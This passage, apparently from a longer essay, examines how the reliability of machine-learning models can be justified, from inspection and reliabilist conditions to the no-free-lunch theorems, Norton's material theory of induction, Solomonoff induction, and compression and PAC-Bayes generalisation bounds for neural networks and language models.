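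This example does not refute the narrower thesis that inspection is necessary for claims about kinds of input that no test has sampled. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024), Scorzato makes the stronger claim that statistics alone cannot establish any model's reliability, because every model rests on assumptions, and that people can assess those assumptions only if the model is interpretable. He is right that assumptions are unavoidable, but a user can investigate whether future cases come from the same source as the test cases without interpreting the model. His argument is more convincing when the source changes, because the user must then judge whether the regularities the model exploits still hold.

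Kästner and Crook give a different reason to study a system's internals. They argue that safety requires knowing its functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together, and that methods which explain a system piece by piece do not show how the whole works. They recommend looking for this organisation with the coordinated strategies that biologists use to study living things. Knowing it could help engineers anticipate and repair failures, so it is worth seeking even for a system like AlphaFold2, which people can already use justifiably.

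### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a problem for reliabilism in a 2020 lecture, where he held that a single error, if grave enough, can be a reason to stop regarding a system as reliable. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), illustrates the problem with a face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but one day picks out an innocent person. The error hardly changes the system's success rate.

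Durán responds with four conditions for keeping or suspending trust:

- If a serious error does not recur when the program runs again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck. If it does recur, it is probably systematic.
- If conditions change, for example because people start wearing face masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system.
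- If a better reliability indicator becomes available and undermines the old one, users should adopt it.
- The judgement of the relevant community can override the other indicators.

He illustrates the last condition with NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. A doctor who checked her medical history could have found the mistake.

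The rerun condition is of little use for many networks, because a network with fixed weights normally repeats almost all its errors when given the same inputs. The other conditions mostly help after an error has happened or someone has noticed a change. They do not limit how often serious errors will occur, and Durán concedes that his conditions probably do not cover every case. But one grave error cannot always be enough to end trust, because no doctor would then qualify as reliable. A certificate could instead set a maximum rate for each severity of error, although very low rates are hard to verify by testing.

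Inspecting a system may not reveal how it will fail. Another of Durán's examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. They could read the code, but they would have seen the danger only if they had compared the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

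### Correctness in nearby cases

Reliability may also be the wrong standard. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that knowledge requires more than a high success rate. Someone who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief and normally good grounds for it, but does not know the time. A court that knows only that one company runs 80% of a city's buses does not know that one of that company's buses caused a particular crash. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time without detecting anything.

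Vandenburgh next considers what philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it is also true in every similar situation where the person would still hold it. The belief in the clock example is unsafe because the person would have believed the same thing at 8:15. For a learned model, the relevant situations are those where it gives the same output.

His main example is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that such models partly relied on irrelevant differences between the collections that supplied the positive and negative images, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Even when such a model correctly detects Covid in a patient, it might have given the same answer for a healthy patient positioned the same way. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the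 models did worse on these images.

The safety condition explains why it matters which features a model relies on, but it does not make inspection necessary. Safety depends on the model's outputs in nearby cases, and a tester who knows which cases are nearby can construct them. DeGrave and colleagues used interpretability methods to decide which images to make, so inspection guided their testing.

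The condition is hard to apply because nobody has a precise measure of nearness. Pixel differences are an unreliable guide. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but barely changes the situation. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a Covid patient's, the pixels are exactly those of a real Covid X-ray, but the situation is far from normal. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility may count as nearby if it is probable enough, given the model's output. Suppose a model answers "Covid" for everyone with Covid or SARS and for nobody else. If one in a thousand of these patients has SARS, a "Covid" verdict is wrong 0.1% of the time, and SARS may be remote enough to ignore. If one in five has SARS, the verdict is wrong 20% of the time, and even the correct verdicts do not give knowledge.

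On this reading, safety is close to reliability where people use the model, which Durán also requires. Yet Vandenburgh says that safety can depend on inputs that may never occur. He describes a model that distinguishes gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water. It could be very reliable in the wild, but it would fail if someone pasted a warbler onto a picture of the sea. Such pictures may be too rare to count if nearness means probability. If they do count, safety requires more than local reliability, and Vandenburgh needs another account of which unlikely cases matter.

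### What inspection leaves open

Durán's main evidence that inspection is not sufficient is a face-recognition study. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. Durán reports the network's score of 0.954 as 95% accuracy, but the score is the area under a curve that compares hits with false alarms. It means the network would correctly rank a pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs.

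A perfect description of the network's computation might show that it measures the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. This would explain the score, but it would give no reason to believe that a person with such a face is a criminal. Justifying that belief would require knowledge about crime, which a description of the network does not contain. Inspection could still give a reason to distrust the network, for example by showing that it relies on the lighting.

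Finding that a model uses an irrelevant feature is also inconclusive. It is a warning sign, but the model may still always give the right answer. In Vandenburgh's example, a model must report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. Since *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, the model is always right even though it uses *y*.

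Inspection can reveal a failure that tests on all four original inputs would miss. If *y* can also be −2, the model fails when *x* is 1, because *z* is then 0.4. With *x* still limited to 0 and 1, the formula shows that the model is right for every *y* above −5/3 and wrong at or below that value whenever *x* is 1. The investigator needs a specification that the output should equal *x* to reach this conclusion, and a user must know which values *y* can take to apply it.

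## The assumption about the world that every inference to new cases needs

Evidence about a learned system covers cases that somebody has examined, but the system's users want it to be right about other cases too. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify drawing conclusions about new cases from examined ones. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen assumes that nature will carry on as before. Logic cannot establish this assumption, because nature could change without contradiction. It is also circular to argue from experience that the assumption will hold because it has held so far, since that argument relies on the same assumption.

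### No free lunch

The counterpart of Hume's problem in learning theory is the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Suppose, for example, that each input consists of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and that the right answer for each of the eight possible inputs is 0 or 1. A learner has seen that the answer is 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 100, and 1 for 011. Each of the other three inputs could have either answer, so 2³ = 8 labellings fit what the learner has seen.

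Two fairly natural rules also fit. The majority rule answers 1 if at least two bits are 1, so it predicts 1 for all three unseen inputs. The *b*-and-*c* rule answers 1 if both *b* and *c* are 1, so it predicts 0 for 101, 0 for 110 and 1 for 111. The table shows how many of each rule's three predictions would be right under each labelling.

| Right answers for 101, 110, 111 | Majority rule | *b*-and-*c* rule |
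|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both rules average 50%, and so does every other rule, because each unseen input has the answer 1 in four labellings and 0 in the other four. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If *m* of the *n* inputs have been seen and there are *k* possible answers, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and equal numbers of them give each answer at any unseen input.

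Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, picking the network that does best on validation data is no more justified than picking the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject this conclusion. They point out that the average treats all labellings as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels of seen inputs would then carry no information about the labels of unseen ones. They accept the weaker conclusion that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation. Each must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the functions that fit the data over others.

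The no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with the guarantee from a held-out test. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between a network's measured and true error on one source, while the theorems concern whether a learning method can be sure of reaching a low true error. If all labellings of a large domain were equally likely, a trained network would almost certainly be wrong on about half of it, and a random test would almost certainly show this. A good score is therefore evidence of low error on the test's source, but it is evidence about inputs that source never produces only if something connects them to the tested ones.

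Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems cannot by itself show which bias to adopt, because learning from those problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes some fixed function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. It receives one number a day and survives only if it returns that number unchanged. Suppose the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the first generation contained every possible function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will return a new number correctly on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the first generation must already contain more of some functions than of others.

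### Guarantees relative to a class of hypotheses

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how learning theory can still prove that some methods are better than others. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a class of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*, states the guarantee for this method. For any source of examples, if the class is not too rich and the sample is large enough,

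P(error of the chosen hypothesis ≤ lowest error in the class + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With enough data, the user can make ε and δ as small as desired. A method that picked the hypothesis with the most training errors would, with the same probability, end up close to the worst in the class. This gives the user a reason to prefer minimising training errors, whatever the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification.

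In the three-bit example, the learner's success depends on which rules are in the class. Suppose prior knowledge has narrowed the class to the majority rule and the *b*-and-*c* rule. The answer for 101 then decides between them, and if one of these rules is true, the learner will be right about the remaining two inputs. But suppose neither rule is true, and the right answer is 1 only for 011. The learner sees that the answer for 101 is 0, chooses the *b*-and-*c* rule and gets 111 wrong. One error in eight is the lowest in the class, so the method still meets its guarantee, but the learner cannot detect the mistake from the six examples it has seen.

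Nor does the theory choose the class. In the evolution example, the survivors of the first three days include creatures that compute *f*₁(*x*) = *x* and creatures that compute

*f*₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

with results reduced to the range 0 to 18 by taking the remainder after division by 19. Given 0, *f*₁ returns 0 and *f*₂ returns 9. The first belongs to the class of functions of the form *ax* + *b*, and the second to the class of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. Each class has 361 members, so a guarantee that depends only on the size of the class is the same for both. Most people think the second class is contrived, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this judgement is itself a bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that a method can have a justification relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute one.

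Sterkenburg does not think this should lead to scepticism, because people always start from beliefs they have no serious reason to doubt, and a useful theory helps them improve on those beliefs. But he concedes that the classical theory has trouble with deep networks. Their architectures can express too many functions to meet the theory's condition on the richness of the hypothesis class, and the training procedure seems to add its own bias. In practice, nobody states the class of hypotheses that a large network's training favours, so a user cannot easily compare it with what is known about the domain.

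### Local facts

Hume looked for a single principle behind all inductive inferences. Sterkenburg reports an objection from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, just as everyone has a mother but no woman is the mother of everyone.

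Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, develops this thought with an example. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, and chemists safely conclude that all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain why one is better. Norton attributes the difference to a fact about chemistry. Samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points.

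Norton calls a fact that justifies an inference in this way its material postulate, and he holds that all induction depends on such facts. A universal principle could not replace them. The world is uniform in only some respects, so the claim that nature is uniform is false unless it specifies those respects, and then it is no longer universal. A practical advantage of his view is that a chemist who doubts an inference about melting points can investigate whether the substance is an element, whereas nobody can investigate whether nature is uniform in general.

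One worry is that people know the licensing facts only through earlier inductions. Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* describes how the material theory is meant to stop this regress. On this account, rules get their justification from facts, and facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justifying. This may settle whether an inference is good, but it is not enough for a certificate. Other people must be able to check a certificate, so they need evidence that the licensing fact holds. Norton's theory does show that a bridging assumption should be a specific claim about the domain, and one that could turn out to be false.

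In *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, Spelda and Stritecky apply the theory to neural networks. Their main example is Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a much smaller one that can learn the task about as well by itself. To find the smaller network, engineers train the large one, delete the weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and train again, usually repeating the cycle several times. For more complex networks and data, they have to reset the weights to values from early in training instead. The small network does worse if it starts from fresh random weights, so its size alone does not explain the result.

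Spelda and Stritecky argue that before pruning, a network is justified by the success of its general-purpose architecture elsewhere. Pruning adapts the network to local facts in the training data, and these facts can justify its generalisations. Spelda and Stritecky cite a finding by Morcos and others that small networks found using one collection of natural images can also perform well on other collections, which suggests that the collections share the relevant facts.

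Spelda and Stritecky's argument requires all later cases to be independent draws from the same fixed source as the training data. Most of the justification comes from this condition, because when it holds, a held-out test already justifies relying on the network for that source, pruned or not. Otherwise, pruning may preserve a pattern that fails on new cases. The link between ink marks and skin cancer in some image collections is also a local fact, and a pruned network could match the original's accuracy by continuing to rely on it. Spelda and Stritecky accept that their justification lapses if the source changes. They would then turn to a method from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which keeps reweighting rival models by their past success.

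### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues think local assumptions cannot explain why general-purpose AI models do well on so many kinds of task. They argue that the explanation must come from universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. This method treats every computer program as a predictor, gives a program *n* bits long a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and forecasts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

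The method's main guarantee limits how much worse its forecasts can be than those of any given program. A forecaster's loss is measured in bits. It loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, and two bits if it gave 1/4. The probability that the average gives to any sequence of data is at least the program's probability for that sequence times the program's weight. A program 20 bits long has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the average's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

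A program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure it from an "information vantage point", which includes all the software and data that the predictor can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for instance, but anyone with access to a copy can refer to it by its title. They prove that another predictor can outperform the method by at most a small constant plus the information about the data that the other predictor's code contains and the vantage point lacks. They claim that no realistic alternative will be much better, not that the method's forecasts will be accurate.

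Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, had raised several objections to this approach a few months earlier, including one that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence in which each new bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence, so no predictor that a computer can run is universal. Solomonoff's method escapes the argument only because no computer can carry it out, and every practical approximation loses the universality that was supposed to be the method's advantage.

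He also argues that calling a real system an approximation of Solomonoff's method means little, because any learning algorithm counts as one under some choice of the underlying computer and the limits on its running time. This weakens the suggestion by Ebtekar and colleagues that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction.

The choice of language is a further problem. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data, each one is the shortest to describe in some language. The information vantage point is a reasonable reply, because it ties the language to what the predictor already has, but it still assumes that new cases are predictable from that information. Whether they are is a fact about the world, which the theorem does not establish.

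The argument therefore supports less than its title suggests. It shows that any justification of learning that starts from complete ignorance must end in an assumed preference among functions. But a certificate for one system in one domain can start from what people already know about elements, lungs or road traffic, provided it states that knowledge among its assumptions.

### Knowing the function and knowing that it fits the world

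The functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ also show the limits of inspection. Anyone can work out from the formulas what each function returns for all nineteen inputs. But the formulas do not show whether the right answer for 0 is 0 or 9, because that depends on the process that produced the data. Similarly, inspecting a network can at best show which function it computes. Showing that this function also gives the right answers on unseen cases requires separate evidence.

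The exception is a task with a specification. The sum of 347 and 85 is 432 by definition. If an investigator establishes, for example by formal proof, that a network computes *a* + *b* for every pair of operands in its domain, then the claim that it adds correctly there needs no assumption about unseen cases. Muhlstein, who argues that all learning is relative to prior beliefs, allows a similar exception in a footnote. He says this may not apply to problems like chess, where the rules determine what follows from a move. But a specification of addition doesn't determine whether a sum is what the user needs. For example, adding the volumes of a litre of alcohol and a litre of water gives two litres, but the mixture has a slightly smaller volume.

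Medical diagnosis has no such specification. Suppose an investigator finds that a network reports pneumonia exactly when the cloudy area in a lung X-ray exceeds a certain size. The investigator can then predict what the network will report for any X-ray, including those from hospitals where it was never tested. But pneumonia is a condition of the patient's body, and its definition does not determine what the patient's X-ray will look like. Heart failure can also make the lungs look cloudy, so the network will raise more false alarms at a hospital with many heart failure patients. If doctors wrote a rule for reading X-rays and used it as the specification, a network that followed the rule would be correct, but the rule might still fail to detect pneumonia.

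The description is still valuable because it changes what the user has to assume. Without it, the user must assume that new patients resemble the old ones in every respect that matters to the network, and nobody can list those respects. With it, the user needs to know how often cloudy areas of that size go with pneumonia at the new hospital, and how often pneumonia occurs there without them. In Norton's terms, inspection has identified the local fact on which the inference depends, and doctors can check whether it holds by measuring both rates.

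### What training puts into the weights

This distinction may seem to treat a trained network as an arbitrary formula. Training adjusted the weights in response to real data, so they should carry information about the world. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues supports this to some extent. If a predictor does substantially better than universal induction from a given vantage point, its code must contain information about the data that was not available there. Universal induction is an ideal method that nobody can run, but similar reasoning makes it plausible that AlphaFold2's weights contain information about proteins that earlier prediction methods lacked.

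That inference goes from successful prediction to information in the code. Certifying a network from its weights requires the reverse inference, and the three-bit example shows why this is harder. The five training examples are the same under all eight labellings, so training on them with a fixed random seed produces the same weights whichever labelling is true. The weights therefore provide no evidence about the answer for 111 beyond what the five examples and prior knowledge already provide. The same reasoning applies to any inputs that a larger training set leaves unseen.

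Some of what makes a network generalise doesn't come from the data. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss networks that other researchers trained on the output of randomly generated programs. These networks did well on unseen inputs, even though the training data were compatible with any behaviour on those inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the data alone cannot explain the success, and they recommend studying what bias the architecture and the training algorithm have before training begins.

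Using the weights as evidence about new cases requires assuming that the regularities recorded in training also hold for those cases. A network that relies on the ink marks doctors draw on skin has recorded a real pattern in its training images, but that pattern is no help at a clinic where doctors don't make such marks. Similarly, tree rings are good evidence about past summers, but using them to forecast next summer also requires an assumption about how stable the climate is.

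Inspection helps most when it uncovers a regularity supported by independent evidence. Suppose an investigator finds that a network trained on the positions of a few planets computes gravity with an inverse-square law. Astronomers have tested this law on moons, comets and double stars, none of which were in the training data. They would therefore have good reason to trust the network's predictions for a newly discovered asteroid, and to expect small errors for objects very close to the Sun, where the law is slightly inaccurate. They could not apply this evidence to the network without knowing which function it computes.

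## Guarantees drawn from the simplicity of the learned function

The inverse-square law fits on one line, while a table of the planetary positions it predicts would fill many pages. Many people would trust the law more on new cases because it is so short. A theorem in learning theory seems to support them. It bounds a network's error on new inputs by its training error plus a term that grows with the length of the network's description. That length depends on the trained weights, so the bound is based partly on structural evidence.

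### From description length to a limit on error

Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the guarantee for a held-out test, applies to a network chosen without looking at the test cases. Training error breaks this condition, because training picks the weights that do well on exactly those cases. The remedy is to apply the inequality to every network that training could have produced, in such a way that it very probably holds for all of them at once:

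1. Before seeing the data, choose a code that gives each possible network its own string of bits. No string may be the beginning of another. It follows that if *K* is the length of a string, the values of 2⁻ᴷ for all the strings add up to at most 1.
2. Choose the total risk δ that the guarantee fails, for example 5%. Give each network the share δ × 2⁻ᴷ of this risk. By step 1, the shares add up to at most δ.
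3. For any one network and *n* independent training examples, the chance that true error exceeds training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). Set this equal to the network's share of the risk and solve for ε.
4. The chance that at least one network exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network therefore satisfies

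true error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

This compression bound holds for all the networks at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. It remains valid even if a team computes it for a hundred networks and keeps the best. Selecting the best of a hundred networks by their scores on a test set would weaken the guarantee that the test set provides.

No general method can find the shortest description of a network, which is the shortest program that outputs its weights. But as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), a generalisation guarantee needs only an upper limit on that program's length, and any compressed file of the weights provides one.

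Suppose there are a million training examples and δ is 5%. A network that compresses to 100,000 bits gets a margin of 0.19, so if it makes no training errors, its true error is at most 19%. At 10 million bits the margin is 1.86, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. The margin reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example, but a network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 bits per example. For a margin of one percentage point, the description could be only 284 bits long, about as much as 36 characters of text. If engineers choose the network before the data arrive, no description is needed, so the description length *K* is 0 and the formula becomes the one for a held-out test.

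### Networks that fit random labels

The classical theory gives every network in a class the same margin between training error and true error. This margin depends on how rich the class is. Theorists often measure richness by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split the corners of a triangle into two groups in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in the plane in all sixteen ways, so lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. If a class has a finite VC dimension, then on a large enough sample the training errors of all its functions are very probably close to their true errors, whatever the source of the data. This property is called uniform convergence.

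In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how little this theory explains about neural networks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn describe the experiment in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026). Zhang's team replaced the training labels in a standard image collection with random ones. Popular networks still reached nearly perfect training accuracy, although the labels had no relation to the images. With the original labels, the same networks fitted the training data and also did well on new images.

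If labels are assigned at random from ten equally common classes, every network is wrong on 90% of new cases. A network that fits random training labels perfectly therefore has a gap of 90 points between its training error and its true error. A margin that depends only on the function class and the number of examples must be at least that large. The same margin applies when the labels are correct, so even then it rules out almost no values of the true error.

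The part of the class that training can reach is not simple either, because the same training procedure also reached the networks that fit random labels. Regularisation, a family of techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, could not account for the networks' performance on new images. When the researchers switched off three common techniques, the networks still did nearly as well. Most networks could also still fit random labels very closely with some of these techniques switched on.

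Noisy data cause a similar problem. If a tenth of the labels in a source are unpredictable, every network's true error stays at or above some fixed level, however much data it is trained on. A network with no training errors then has a gap at least that large between its training error and its true error, so a margin that shrinks to zero with more data cannot be correct for it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) extended the objection to classes containing only the networks that training is likely to produce. In examples they constructed, such networks were accurate on nearly all new inputs, yet for a typical dataset, at least one of them got most of the data wrong. A single margin that holds for all of these networks must therefore be close to 100%.

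The compression bound gives different margins to different networks. A network that has memorised a million random labels must contain about 3.3 million bits, because running it on the images recovers the labels, and almost no list of a million random labels from ten classes has a shorter description. Its margin is 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network with a true error of 90%. If a second network, trained on correct labels, compresses to 100,000 bits, its margin is 0.19. The two networks have the same architecture, training procedure, number of examples and training error, so only the trained weights can account for the difference.

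### Bounds for distributions over weights

A compressed file has to specify one exact setting of the weights, even if slightly different weights would work just as well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this unneeded precision by applying to a probability distribution over weights. The network draws new weights from the distribution for each input, and the bound limits its average error.

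Engineers choose a reference distribution *Q*⁰ over networks, called the prior, without using the data on which they will compute the bound. Training then produces another distribution, *Q*. The bound's complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*Q*⁰), which measures how far *Q* has moved from the prior. If each weight follows a bell curve of fixed width, a weight whose centre moves by two standard deviations adds 2 to the divergence, equivalent to 2.9 bits of code, while a weight whose centre does not move adds nothing. If *Q* contains just one network and the prior gives that network probability 2⁻ᴷ, the divergence is *K* ln 2, the same term as in the compression bound.

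Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, state one such bound. With *B* = (KL(*Q*‖*Q*⁰) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n*, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ (√(average training error + *B*) + √*B*)²

For a million examples, no training errors and a divergence of 100,000 bits, this bound on the error rate is 14%, compared with 19% for the compression bound. The improvement comes from a formula that is tighter when training error is low.

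Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues credit Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks that have many more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy obtained them by training networks to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, instead of training as usual and computing the bound afterwards.

"Non-vacuous" is a low standard, because a 99% bound on the error rate meets it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call a bound tight only if it has the same order of magnitude as the best test errors reported for the dataset. They call a learning method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a network and to give it a tight certificate. Their method trains a prior on 50% to 80% of the data, then trains the final distribution on all the data and computes the bound on the part that the prior did not use.

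The researchers tried this on four datasets of between 3,751 and 11,183 examples, using small networks with 100 units in each hidden layer. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on 90% of the data and computed test-set bounds from the remaining 10%. The two kinds of certificate were competitive on the full datasets, but the self-certified networks had clearly tighter bounds when at least three quarters of the data was discarded. With 98% discarded, Spambase, a spam-detection dataset, had only 92 examples left. Its test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while its PAC-Bayes bound was below 20%.

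Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison divides the data. The test-set bound used ten per cent of the 92 cases, or about nine, and even a perfect score on nine cases would limit the error only to about 31% at the confidence level they used. The PAC-Bayes bound used between a fifth and a half of the data. They also tried several divisions and kept the one with the best certificate. A strict guarantee would have to split the risk δ across all the divisions tried. Foong and others had earlier found, on artificial data with one-dimensional inputs, that PAC-Bayes bounds were at best about as tight as test-set bounds.

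The data kept back from the prior also serve much like a test set. If further training barely moves the weights, the divergence is close to zero and the result is nearly an ordinary test-set bound for the prior network. The divergence accounts for the network also learning from the certifying examples. Training on these examples is useful when data are scarce, but much of the evidence is still performance on examples that the prior network had not seen.

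The certificate also applies to a network with random weights, which takes more computation to run and certify than an ordinary one. It has twice as many parameters, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues sampled 150,000 networks to compute each certificate.

### Bounds for language models

Language models break several of the theorem's conditions. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Their usual loss, measured in bits, grows without limit as the probability given to the actual next token nears zero. The models are also very large compared with the number of examples.

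Lotfi and colleagues worked around each of these obstacles. They treated a whole document as one example, assuming that documents are drawn independently from a common source. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a share of 10%, the loss on a token cannot exceed about 19 bits.

They dealt with size by training a model that was compressible from the start. Before training, they generated random starting weights and a fixed random rule for expanding a short list of numbers into changes to many of the weights. Training adjusted only this list. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild the model from the list, so the code needs to contain little else. They then rounded each number to one of a few values and compressed the result.

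They first applied the method to a language model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and trained the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. To save time, they measured training error on a random sample of 10,000 documents and added a term to the bound to account for the sampling error. The table gives the loss in bits per token.

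| Predictor | Measured on validation text | Upper limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |
| Compressed model | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Ordinary model | 4.35 | 70.76 |

The bound for the compressed model is non-vacuous because 12.12 bits is below the loss from random guessing. But a loss of 12.12 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 4,450 equally likely tokens, while the ordinary model's loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 20. Under the bound, the compressed model's first guess for the next token could also be wrong up to 96.4% of the time, and the right token could be missing from its top 100 guesses up to 58.3% of the time. Lotfi and colleagues report that this model often produces ungrammatical text.

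The ordinary model predicts new text far better than the compressed one, even though its bound is vacuous. A long description therefore only prevents this theorem from showing that a network generalises well. It is not evidence that the network generalises badly. The result also gives no guarantee for the model people would use, because compression during training produced a different and much weaker model.

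Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to models with up to 849 million parameters and concluded that larger models have better bounds, but their figures only partly support this. The bound on loss was 12.12 bits for the smallest model and between 11.95 and 12.10 for the larger ones, with no steady trend as size increased. The bound on how often the right token is missing from the top 100 guesses was lowest for the smallest model. They tuned the smallest model more thoroughly, so better bounds may be possible for the others.

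In another experiment, they shuffled the tokens in each training sequence. The bounds got worse, and the one for the model's first guess became vacuous. The theorem still holds for shuffled text, but shuffling removes regularities that a short list of numbers could capture, so the tightness of the bound depends on how much regularity the data contain.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) proposes counting every token as a data point. The margin depends mainly on *K*/*n*, so with a thousand times as many data points, a description a thousand times longer would get the same margin. Models would then need much less compression. But successive tokens depend on one another, so the proof would need a different theorem in place of the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality.

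### The argument for Occam's razor

The compression bound is tighter for networks with shorter codes, but it holds for any coding language chosen without looking at the training data. By Muhlstein's theorem, the choice of language determines which function has the shortest code. The bound therefore does not prove Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whose textbook presents a version of the bound, conclude that no function is inherently better at generalising than another.

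Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that replacing a class of simple functions with an equally large class of complicated ones gives the same guarantee. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* therefore treats simplicity as a property of classes of functions instead of individual functions. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of a class's simplicity. The curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way as α varies.

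Sterkenburg argues for a preference for simple classes without assuming that the world is simple. The preference is a means to a model-relative guarantee of coming close to the best function in a class. Such a guarantee is possible only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and it is stronger if the dimension is lower. Anyone who wants the guarantee should therefore express what they know about the problem as a class that is as simple as their knowledge allows.

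Prior knowledge limits this preference for simple classes. The simplest class contains a single function, which leaves nothing to learn, and even the best function in a very small class may be a bad one. People often know too little about a problem to justify a class small enough for a useful guarantee. Sterkenburg addresses this difficulty in a sequel on regularisation, also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. The user arranges many classes in a sequence and gives them weights that sum to at most 1. Curves might be ordered by degree, with weight 1/2 for straight lines, 1/4 for quadratics and so on. The learner then minimises training error plus a penalty that is larger for richer classes and for lower weights. It chooses a cubic over a simpler curve only if the cubic reduces the training error by more than it increases the penalty. If each class contains just one function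 and the weights follow code lengths, the penalty is essentially the margin in the compression bound.

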